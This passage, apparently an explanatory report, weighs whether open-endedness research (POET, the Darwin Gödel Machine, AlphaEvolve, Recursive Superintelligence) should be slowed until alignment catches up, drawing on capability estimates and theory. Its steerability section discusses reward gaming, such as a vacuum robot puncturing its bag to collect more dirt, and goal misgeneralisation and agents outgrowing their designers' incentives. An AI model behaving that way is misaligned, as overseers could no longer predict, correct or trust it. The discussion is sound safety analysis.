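# Should open-endedness research be slowed until alignment catches up?

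## What is open-endedness research, and what is the case for slowing it?

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. The usual example is biological evolution, which has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain over billions of years and shows no sign of stopping. Open-endedness research is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to build software with this property. Most machine learning works towards a target set by an engineer, and the run ends when the program reaches the target or gets stuck. An open-ended system has no final target and keeps generating tasks, behaviours, designs or discoveries, building later ones on earlier ones.

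In 2017, *Open-endedness*, an introduction by Stanley, Lehman and Soros, described the subject as a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. Large language models have since made its methods more powerful, and some of the field's best-known researchers now hope to use them to build AI that improves itself. That raises the question of whether to slow the work for a time. The case for doing so is that open-ended methods make AI more capable but less steerable, meaning harder for people to predict, direct and correct. The work should therefore wait until interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model and why it acts as it does) and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend) catch up.

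### Search without a fixed goal

A search algorithm tries out candidates and keeps some of them, and its results depend heavily on how it chooses which to keep. A conventional evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs or designs roughly as a farmer breeds cattle, keeps whatever scores best on its target. It discards any oddity that does not raise the score immediately. Stanley and colleagues give the example of a wing's precursor, which does not yet improve performance. Novelty search, which Stanley and Lehman devised, ignores the target and keeps whatever behaves differently from everything before it. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that on average walked significantly better than those a conventional algorithm bred for walking.

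Novelty search still runs out of new behaviors eventually, because a maze has only so many places to go. A process that never ends needs new problems as well as new solutions. In nature, solutions can create new problems. Trees were a solution to the problem of surviving, and once they existed, giraffes could evolve to feed on them.

Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET (Wang et al., 2019), is a small attempt to copy that trick. It trains simulated two-legged robots to walk across obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network drives each robot's hips and knees, and a short list of numbers describes each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations.

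- It makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers of an existing one, provided the walker on that course already scores 200 points or so. It rejects any new course on which a current walker scores under 50 (too hard) or over 300 (too easy), and favours those least like the courses it already has.
- It trains each walker a little further on its own course.
- Every so often it tries the walkers on one another's courses, and where a visitor outscores the resident, the visitor takes over.

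A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points. To test whether POET's indirect method mattered, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses none. The team also tried a sequence of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target, with as much computation as POET had used on it, and that fell short too.

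The comparison favors POET, because the researchers could test only courses that POET had already solved, and they had only one POET score for each. It is still good evidence that the route to a solution matters. Skills learned on one course made others solvable, and nobody could have predicted which. In a sequel, *Enhanced POET* (2020), the researchers asked the larger question behind the toy robots, which is whether an algorithm with enough computation could keep inventing and solving more diverse and complex challenges without limit.

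### A definition with an observer in it

Television static is new at every instant, but nobody would call it inventive, so open-endedness needs a more precise definition than "producing new things". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that has become the common reference point. A system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when its successive artifacts are both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as an aircraft design, a proof or a way of playing a game.

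In symbols, suppose the observer has seen every artifact up to time t and uses a statistical model to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss, which measures how bad that prediction turns out to be, and E for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead one looks, something later will be harder still to predict. The system is learnable if

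∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ between t and T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Pick any future artifact, and an observer who has seen more of the history will predict it better than one who has seen less.

Television static meets the learnability condition for a while, as the observer works out that every pattern is equally likely, but then it fails the novelty condition because there is nothing left to learn. A television that jumps at random to unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, because each jump is a surprise and the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Both conditions also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't understand them, and a superintelligent alien understands them but finds nothing new. Only the human engineering student finds them both novel and learnable.

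Read literally, the conditions are very demanding, since novelty must never run out and every extra piece of history must help. The definition therefore allows a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with about 25 billion task variants. It kept surprising its observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. POET will also plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain its list of numbers can describe.

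AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, counts as open-ended on this definition. The artifacts are the successive strategies it produced in training. They were novel because they included winning moves that professionals would hardly ever play. They were learnable because people who studied them improved their results against the program. AlphaGo also kept finding strategies that beat even those who had studied the earlier ones. It played only Go, so it was open-ended but not general.

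A language model trained on a fixed dataset is the reverse case. The model could learn the data only because it has a learnable pattern, so an observer who models the same data will eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp, because a person with an ordinary memory may never exhaust such a model, developers retrain models on fresh data, and a model can recombine ideas within a single long conversation. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition and describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have lasting memory in between. Anyone who wanted to restrict "open-ended" systems would have to choose an observer, a time horizon and a point on that continuum.

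### From artificial worlds to code that rewrites itself

The field grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. In Tierra, a world that Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves inside a shared memory. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the arms races that broke out there between parasites and hyperparasites. Mark Bedau proposed a way of measuring open-endedness in 1992, and a later world, Alastair Channon's Geb, met its highest standard. But Stanley and colleagues remark that anybody watching these worlds could see creatures learning to chase one another and not much else. Novelty search then extended the idea beyond simulated ecosystems. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside the neural networks that solve them, a direct precursor to POET's pairing of environments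 with agents.

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind POET, set a much larger goal for this work in *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune observed that most researchers were discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, assuming that somebody would eventually fit them together. *AI-GAs* instead proposed an AI-generating algorithm that would learn as much as possible automatically. It would need to design neural network architectures, the learning methods themselves, and suitable training environments. Clune argued that this could work because Darwinian evolution had already produced the human mind. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three tasks, and described POET as a first step towards it.

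Earlier systems could produce endless variation but had no good way of telling an interesting variation from a pointless one. Language models removed that obstacle. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned roughly what people find interesting, and can also propose sensible changes to a text or a program. One such system, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft using a language model that sets its next task and stores working skills in a library. Another, FunSearch, evolves computer programs that express new mathematical results. According to Sheth and colleagues, it took about a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing items into bins. In 2025 Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which, as Fortune (2025) reported, evolves its own code to do better on a benchmark test.

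The work has since moved into a company founded to pursue it. Recursive Superintelligence is led by Richard Socher, and its founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the 2024 definition, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an announcement by GV, an investor.

### Open-endedness and self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design better ones in turn. People often confuse it with open-endedness, which Socher treats as a means of achieving it. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher says the company's approach is to "use open-endedness to get to recursive self-improvement". Der Spiegel (2026) likewise presents open-ended algorithms as the kind of procedure researchers write to develop self-improving AI.

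Open-endedness and recursive self-improvement can each exist without the other. POET is open-ended, but its walkers never design anything, so they can't build a better POET. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described AI that speeds up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in remarks that Fortune quoted, and such AI can serve entirely conventional goals. Clune made a similar distinction in 2019 between AI-generating algorithms and open-ended ones. An AI-generating algorithm could stop as soon as it had produced a machine that passed the Turing test, while an algorithm that endlessly composed new music would be open-ended but never produce general AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine is both open-ended and self-improving.

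The difference matters for policy because a delay aimed at open-endedness would not affect a laboratory whose models write most of its code in pursuit of fixed benchmarks. That laboratory might be much closer to self-improvement than open-endedness researchers who evolve obstacle courses.

### Changing the order of inventions

The case for a delay comes from a more general idea, differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a ban could completely stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. But people have some control over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom advised slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He wanted vaccines, for example,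 to come before biological weapons.

The same paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because its dangers would have to be faced eventually and it could help against other dangers. The principle does not by itself settle whether a technology should be sped up or slowed down. Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, places it alongside the proposal to slow the development of machine superintelligence. A passage from the book, reproduced in the forum post *Differential technological development*, adds that those who control research funding can change when a technology is developed and by whom.

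Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They would delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it: safety technologies, defensive technologies, and safer substitutes. This works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates why order matters with an alternative history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. Nothing in particular ruled out that order, and it would have spared the New World its great epidemics.

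Applied to AI, the principle makes open-endedness research a candidate for slowing, and interpretability and alignment the safety technologies to speed up. But one can follow the principle without delaying anything, by spending more on safety. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, thinks speeding up safety technologies deserves more attention than it gets, because attempts to control a technology so often fail to contain it. Advocates of delay need to explain why more money for alignment would not be enough.

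"Slowing" can also mean several different policies. A ban forbids something with no end date, as the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons did before any army had used one. A delay lasts until some condition is met. In a 2002 thought experiment, for example, Bostrom wanted states to restrict molecular assemblers until there were defences against self-replicating machines. A funding cut leaves research legal but removes one source of money. American law cut off federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, but, as Sandberg notes, private money and several states kept the field going. A condition on deployment lets research proceed but requires tests before release or use, like the compulsory audits that Sheth and colleagues want for sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Waiting for alignment is a delay, so its advocates need to explain what would end it.

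### The five premises

The case for a delay rests on five claims.

1. Open-endedness research adds capability that AI would otherwise gain later or not at all. If it is a sideshow, postponing it buys very little.
2. It reduces steerability, and does so by more than other routes to the same capability.
3. Alignment and interpretability would gain from the time. Months that pass without better methods at the end of them are only a postponement.
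4. Governments, funders or laboratories can slow this line on its own, without the work moving to another country, another company or another name.
5. The knowledge lost to the delay, including knowledge about safety, is worth less than the risk avoided.

The argument holds only if all of these claims are true. Someone who gave each one a four-in-five chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance.

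The claims are not independent, though, and support for one can weaken another. The more capability open-ended methods add, the more reason everyone has to keep using them, which makes it harder to slow this line of research on its own. If the problems with steering open-ended systems are unique to them, the second claim gets stronger, but the third gets weaker because alignment work on ordinary models may do less to solve those problems. Milder policies need fewer of the claims. A condition on deployment, for example, can work even if nobody can slow the research.

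### Who holds what

Few if any authors defend all five claims. The two about the technology itself have the widest support, much of it from people who build these systems. Hughes and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, hold that open-endedness is essential to any superhuman AI and describe such systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". Clune wrote in 2019 that the AI-generating path might be the fastest to general AI, and that it was "more dangerous" than building a machine piece by piece. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a basic tension between creativity and control. Researchers have an interest in believing that their own field will lead to superintelligence, so their claims about capability need checking against results. Their warnings about danger carry more weight because they go against that interest.

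Far fewer people support the three claims about delay. Hughes and colleagues want to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the safety solutions may depend on how the system is designed. Clune continues to build the technology and argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that someone will invent it anyway. Bostrom, and Sandbrink and colleagues, make a general case for changing the order in which technologies are developed, but take no position on open-endedness research.

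Sheth and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, come closest to making a case for a delay. They argue that continual novelty makes open-ended (OE) systems harder to predict and control, and their main position is that the risks "must be addressed preemptively before further development". Taken alone, that sentence is a call for a pause, but they write later that their position is "not that OE development should be broadly constrained" and that creativity need not wait until safety is fully understood. The paper's title mentions only deployment. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from one co-author's institute, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, says that safety research must advance "alongside capabilities", which is nearly what Hughes and colleagues asked for two years earlier.

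## How much capability does open-ended learning add?

Slowing open-endedness research lowers risk only if the research would make AI more capable than it would otherwise become. The people who build open-ended systems expect it to. The measured gains from these systems so far are real but narrow, and most of the recent growth in AI capability seems to have other causes.

### The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended

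Hughes and colleagues argue that artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), which they define as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, would have to be open-ended. Humans keep inventing things, and each generation adds to the knowledge and technology it inherited. A machine that outdid people at such a wide range of tasks would have to keep inventing too.

That follows almost directly from the definition, but it describes the finished system, not how to build it. A laboratory might train a conventional model on fixed targets until the model was good enough at science to keep making discoveries indefinitely. The result would be open-ended even if open-endedness research had contributed nothing to it.

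Language models learned most of what they know from existing text and images, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the good material may soon run out. They also doubt that more of it would produce open-endedness by itself. They argue that a system on the way to ASI would eventually have to form its own explanations, test them against some source of evidence, throw out the bad ones and decide what to learn from next. They think language models and open-ended algorithms naturally complement each other, because the model's sense of what interests people narrows the search and the algorithm takes the model beyond what it already knows.

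How much capability open-ended learning adds depends largely on whether ordinary reinforcement learning already gives a system enough evidence to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. The model learns from its own attempts, but people usually choose the tasks and define success. If that is enough, open-endedness could be optional even if there is a limit to what models can learn from passive data.

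### The fastest path, and perhaps a sudden one

Clune's 2019 argument is about speed. On what Clune called the manual path, researchers discover building blocks separately, and somebody then has to combine them all. Clune listed several dozen candidate blocks, suspected that many more remained to be found, and noted that the most ambitious attempts to combine them had joined about six to thirteen. Debugging a machine with hundreds of opaque, interacting parts might take a dedicated team years or decades.

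Clune, however, pointed out that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. Computer vision began with hand-written rules, moved to hand-designed features with learning on top, and from about 2012 learned the whole system from data. By 2019, automated search had found neural network designs that beat the best human ones on standard image tests. Clune called the two paths roughly equally promising, but on balance thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely to reach general AI first.

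Clune also thought the arrival could be sudden, once the right components were combined with enough computation. An algorithm missing one component might produce nothing more impressive than obstacle courses for years, then improve very quickly when someone added it. If so, small gains today are weak evidence that the research is harmless. But the same reasoning can be used to explain away any amount of disappointing evidence, so on its own it does little to support the premise.

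Developments since 2019 partly support Clune's argument. Large language models, the largest advance of the period, needed only a handful of hand-designed components and learned nearly everything else, which fits the historical pattern. But they learned it from human text, on an architecture that people had designed, and did not need a program that invented its own worlds, which is the hardest part of the AI-generating programme.

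### What open-ended systems have achieved

AdA, the Google DeepMind agent, is probably the best demonstration of open-ended training in simulation. Its training process favoured tasks the agent could currently learn most from, so the curriculum got harder as the agent improved. Over time, AdA could handle a growing range of environments that its designers had kept out of training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries. Hughes and colleagues describe its adaptation to new 3D tasks as human-level.

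AdA's progress eventually levelled off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to a task space that was not rich enough and a neural network that was not large enough. Although AdA had 25 billion task variants, they were all games in one kind of simulated world. More computation alone would not have made that world richer.

The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. At each step it picks an agent from an archive, and is more likely to pick agents that score well and have produced few descendants. That agent examines its own failures on a benchmark, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. If the changed agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

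After 80 such steps, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The team also tested one version that threw away the archive and always built on the latest agent, and another that kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed. Both did worse, which is direct evidence that the open-ended part of the design helped.

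The underlying language model never changed, however. The machine improved the tools and procedures around the model, such as how it edited files and chose among several attempted fixes. A new model could raise its score without any of this work, and current systems score far above 50% on SWE-bench.

AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, came closer to practical use. A person supplies a problem and a program that scores solutions. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code, and a database stores promising versions to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about three quarters and beat it for about a fifth.

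Google DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and that a faster piece of matrix code it found cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. The faster code is a small example of AI helping to make its successor. When the team removed the evolutionary part and only asked the model to improve the same starting program, the results were worse on the two problems they tested. But each AlphaEvolve run optimises a score that a person fixed in advance, so the system uses search methods from open-endedness research without being fully open-ended.

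### Results from 2026

Researchers have since applied these methods to AI research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that takes research ideas from a language model, writes the code for them and runs the experiments on many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. An evolutionary search that learned from the results found a new method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text. This method scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline, a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The search also found a faster recipe for training a small language model from scratch.

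The results most directly relevant to the premise come from Recursive Superintelligence. They are the company's own claims, although it has released artifacts from the runs for others to inspect. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company says the design "harnesses principles of open-ended algorithms".

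| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and get the lowest loss | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Bring 235 GPU programs closer to the hardware's limit, which scores 1.0 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

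The previous best solution on NanoChat came from a collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. Recursive first removed some minor exploits that raised that solution's score without improving the training, then averaged its results over ten runs. The earlier solution took roughly 1.3 times as long to train to a common standard as Recursive's own. In another test, Recursive's system started from a deliberately plain design and lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The company concedes that this may not be independent rediscovery, since the language models inside the system may already have learned the community's tricks.

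These are solid engineering gains, though the NanoGPT one is only 2.2 seconds. In a press release from Amazon, which supplies the company's computing, Socher said that the system "can outperform years of human optimization". That is a generous description of improvements to small training runs. The comparisons are between a whole company's system and public records, so they don't show how much of the gain came from open-ended search rather than from better models, more computation or good engineers. A fairer test would give the same models and budget to a plain search that always builds on the current best solution.

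It is also unclear how far such gains generalise. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 leading models tried, unaided, to improve the optimiser in the NanoGPT task, some for up to eight days on eight GPUs. The company, which develops AI itself, says it is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun would scale or be used in real model training. Socher (2026), in the talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, likewise distinguishes genuinely self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs on NanoChat.

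All these successes come from problems where a computer can score an attempt easily and reliably. Recursive chose its benchmarks for that reason. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel, argues that the approach breaks down outside such problems. Humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and if the AI can't tell whether its own invention is good, an open-ended loop may stop after one round. Hughes and colleagues hoped that language models would supply this judgement. They supply some of it, but the published gains still depend heavily on scoring rules that people wrote.

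### Where recent progress came from

There is no direct published estimate of how much less capable today's AI would be if nobody had worked on open-endedness since 2019, but there are good figures for the other possible sources of capability gains.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than people tend to assume, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心. Better methods therefore mattered more than training larger models with more computation, but this doesn't explain where the better methods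 came from.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of the capability that open-ended learning adds. Kaplan compares pretraining loss with a capability index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reproduces the figures for four OpenAI models.

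| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than either but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The gains were smaller across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

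Hughes and colleagues were therefore right that passive data would not be enough. The remedy that worked was mostly reinforcement learning, which doesn't require open-endedness. The two overlap when a program generates the reinforcement learning tasks, which is open-ended learning in a broad sense. None of these figures separates generated tasks from human-written ones.

The other candidate is AI that helps with ordinary research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks to look at internal data and interview about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times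 as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

These figures warrant caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that from released models alone one could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace; only the unreleased models rule this out.

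The speedup of the researchers themselves must be larger than the speedup of progress, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Research needs labour, L, and computation for experiments, C, and a simple economic model puts the rate of algorithmic progress at

progress ∝ L^½ × C^½

If C stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Training computation also contributes to capability, and its growth has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. That implies a labour speedup of about four to nine. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a speedup of roughly ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally report.

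Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that C would not have stayed the same. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computation for experiments, which is separate from the computation that trains the final model. Using exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computation, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. One could reply that the company bought the extra computation because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI deserves credit for both, but AI's contribution is large either way.

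METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human direction, though researchers described "signs of life". If Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its new pace is 1.9, AI caused about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or 38% of current progress. On Tadepalli's view the figure is under 24%. These figures are a rough ceiling for open-ended methods, which can account for only a fraction of AI's contribution because much of it consists of models writing code for people who have already decided what they want. The estimate covers one company and leaves out any automatically generated tasks in its reinforcement learning, but it suggests that open-endedness research has so far been a minor source of capability.

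### A small contribution or an essential one

Advocates of delay face a problem whether open-endedness research adds little capability or a lot. If it adds little, a delay would sacrifice little but also achieve little. Anthropic would keep improving its models at about the same rate, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the research is essential, a delay could matter a great deal, but companies that want superhuman AI would then have the most reason to resist it. Recursive, in an announcement quoted by The Decoder, calls self-improvement through open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence".

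A middle position is that open-ended learning adds little capability now but will add a lot later. If so, slowing the research early would disrupt little, since few products depend on it, and would postpone the jump that Clune described. One could also argue that today's models can be made very useful without open-ended methods, and that only the last stretch to superhuman AI needs them. Companies could then keep selling the useful models while the dangerous work was delayed.

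Both versions rest on a forecast, and the people best placed to make it have staked their careers and a company on its being true. Ablations from the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve give it some support, because the archive and the evolutionary search improved results when everything else stayed the same. The METR findings count against it. If AI that helps people pursue fixed targets can already speed up research this much, it might reach self-improvement before open-ended methods are needed, and delaying those methods would have slowed the wrong research.

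## Why might open-ended learning make systems harder to steer?

Even if open-ended methods add little capability today, a delay could be worthwhile if the systems they produce are harder to steer than conventional systems of similar capability. All advanced AI is hard to steer, so difficulty alone would not justify a delay. The theoretical argument that open-ended systems are harder to steer comes largely from people who build them, and it begins with the gap between what a designer wants and what a search produces.

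### Three levels of objectives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can have something like a goal.

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants. It includes things that nobody bothers to state, such as not hurting anyone.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

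An explicit incentive can fail to capture the designer's ideal objective. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. Its designer wants a clean floor, but the robot could earn more by puncturing its own bag and collecting the same dirt forever. An agent can also develop a goal of its own that fits the incentive during training but not later.

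In conventional machine learning, designers usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in an image classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful, probably along with many things nobody asked for. Novelty search, for example, produced walking robots by rewarding only novel behavior. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or hands out research funds. Such a person sets the rules for a whole system but doesn't choose its products, so the products are harder to control.

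### The example of evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues ask what biological evolution would look like if someone had designed it to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewarded only survival and reproduction, not intelligence or benevolence. It did eventually produce human minds, but only in one branch of life and after billions of years, along with organisms such as tapeworms. The designer would have had no obvious way to make it produce minds sooner.

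A second gap is that animals pursue things that led to reproduction in their ancestors' environment, such as food and sex, rather than reproduction itself. Human desires have stayed much the same while people's surroundings have changed. Hunger worked well while food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

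An AI trained by open-ended search could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to pursue a proxy that served it well in its artificial worlds, and nobody would notice the mismatch with the intended goal until the AI was used outside them. But a process that constantly generates new worlds might weed out proxies that work in only one of them. AdA coped with environments that its designers had kept out of training, which shows that its skills carried over, though an AI's skills can carry over to new environments even when its goals don't.

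Ecoffet and colleagues also see something good in the second gap. Humans used their evolved reasoning ability to question their own desires, and built cultures that value justice, art and love for their own sake. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would discard most of this as inefficient. Much AI safety research focuses on the danger of the opposite kind of agent, one completely devoted to a slightly wrong objective. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole planet into them, even though it can understand how trivial the goal is. An agent that could outgrow its incentives might be safer.

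This is reassuring only from the human side of the story. AI developers would be in the position of the imagined designer, who lost control of the product. They would have to hope that agents which outgrow their incentives end up with values that people share. Ecoffet and colleagues note that this may be more likely if moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively correct, is true. In that case, capable reasoners might converge on those claims. Philosophers still dispute moral realism, so it's a poor foundation for a safety plan.

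### Creativity and control

When designers try to close the two gaps by specifying more, they give the search less room to find anything unexpected. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with two societies that want to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The controlled society will probably make much less progress, but the free one may discover new weapons along the way. Nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that gets most of the benefits with little of the risk.

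Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. People bred wolves into dogs, and foxes became tame after only about 30 generations of selective breeding. But an attempt to increase honey production gave rise to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the fox breeders inspected each animal and kept the tame ones in every generation, while the people who released the toads changed an ecosystem and then couldn't control what happened. Open-ended search may therefore be fairly steerable where people can inspect and select what it produces, though they can't inspect everything a fast search produces. It may be much less steerable where they can only set the conditions.

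Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing predictability by running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up in similar places, the outcome was predictable even though no single step was. *Hyperagents* (2026), which Clune co-wrote, gives a small hint of such convergence. It describes an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite its own method of making improvements. In one experiment, the researchers let the system change how it chose which agents to build on, and in every run it soon arrived at variants of the same well-known formula for balancing promising options against untried ones. But every run used language models that had presumably been trained on text about the formula, so the similar results may only reflect that training.

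Steering an open-ended system is a separate problem from predicting it. A developer who dislikes what a conventional agent does can change its objective. Hughes and colleagues point out that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change, and that nobody yet knows how to direct one towards a goal while keeping it open-ended. They regard this as a practical problem as well as a safety one, because a system exploring all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems. A useful system would also have to point out important surprises to its users, who wouldn't know what to look for.

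Sheth and colleagues add speed to the conflict, proposing an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety in which improving any two must make the third worse. They assert this without deriving it, and it's too strong as a general rule, because a better safety test would improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. The triangle can hold only for a system whose designers have already made every improvement of this kind, and safety methods for open-ended systems are nowhere near that stage.

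### What novelty does to a safety judgement

The definition of open-endedness, which requires outputs to be both novel and learnable, might seem to make the problem unavoidable. In a May 2026 preprint of their paper, Sheth and colleagues argue along these lines. Novelty means that an observer whose knowledge stops at time t will always find some later output harder to predict. They assume that an output which is harder to predict is one to which the observer gives a lower probability. Write P(t, T) for the probability that this observer gives to the output at time T, and E again for the average over chance. Their conclusion is then

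∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[P(t, T′)] < E[P(t, T)]

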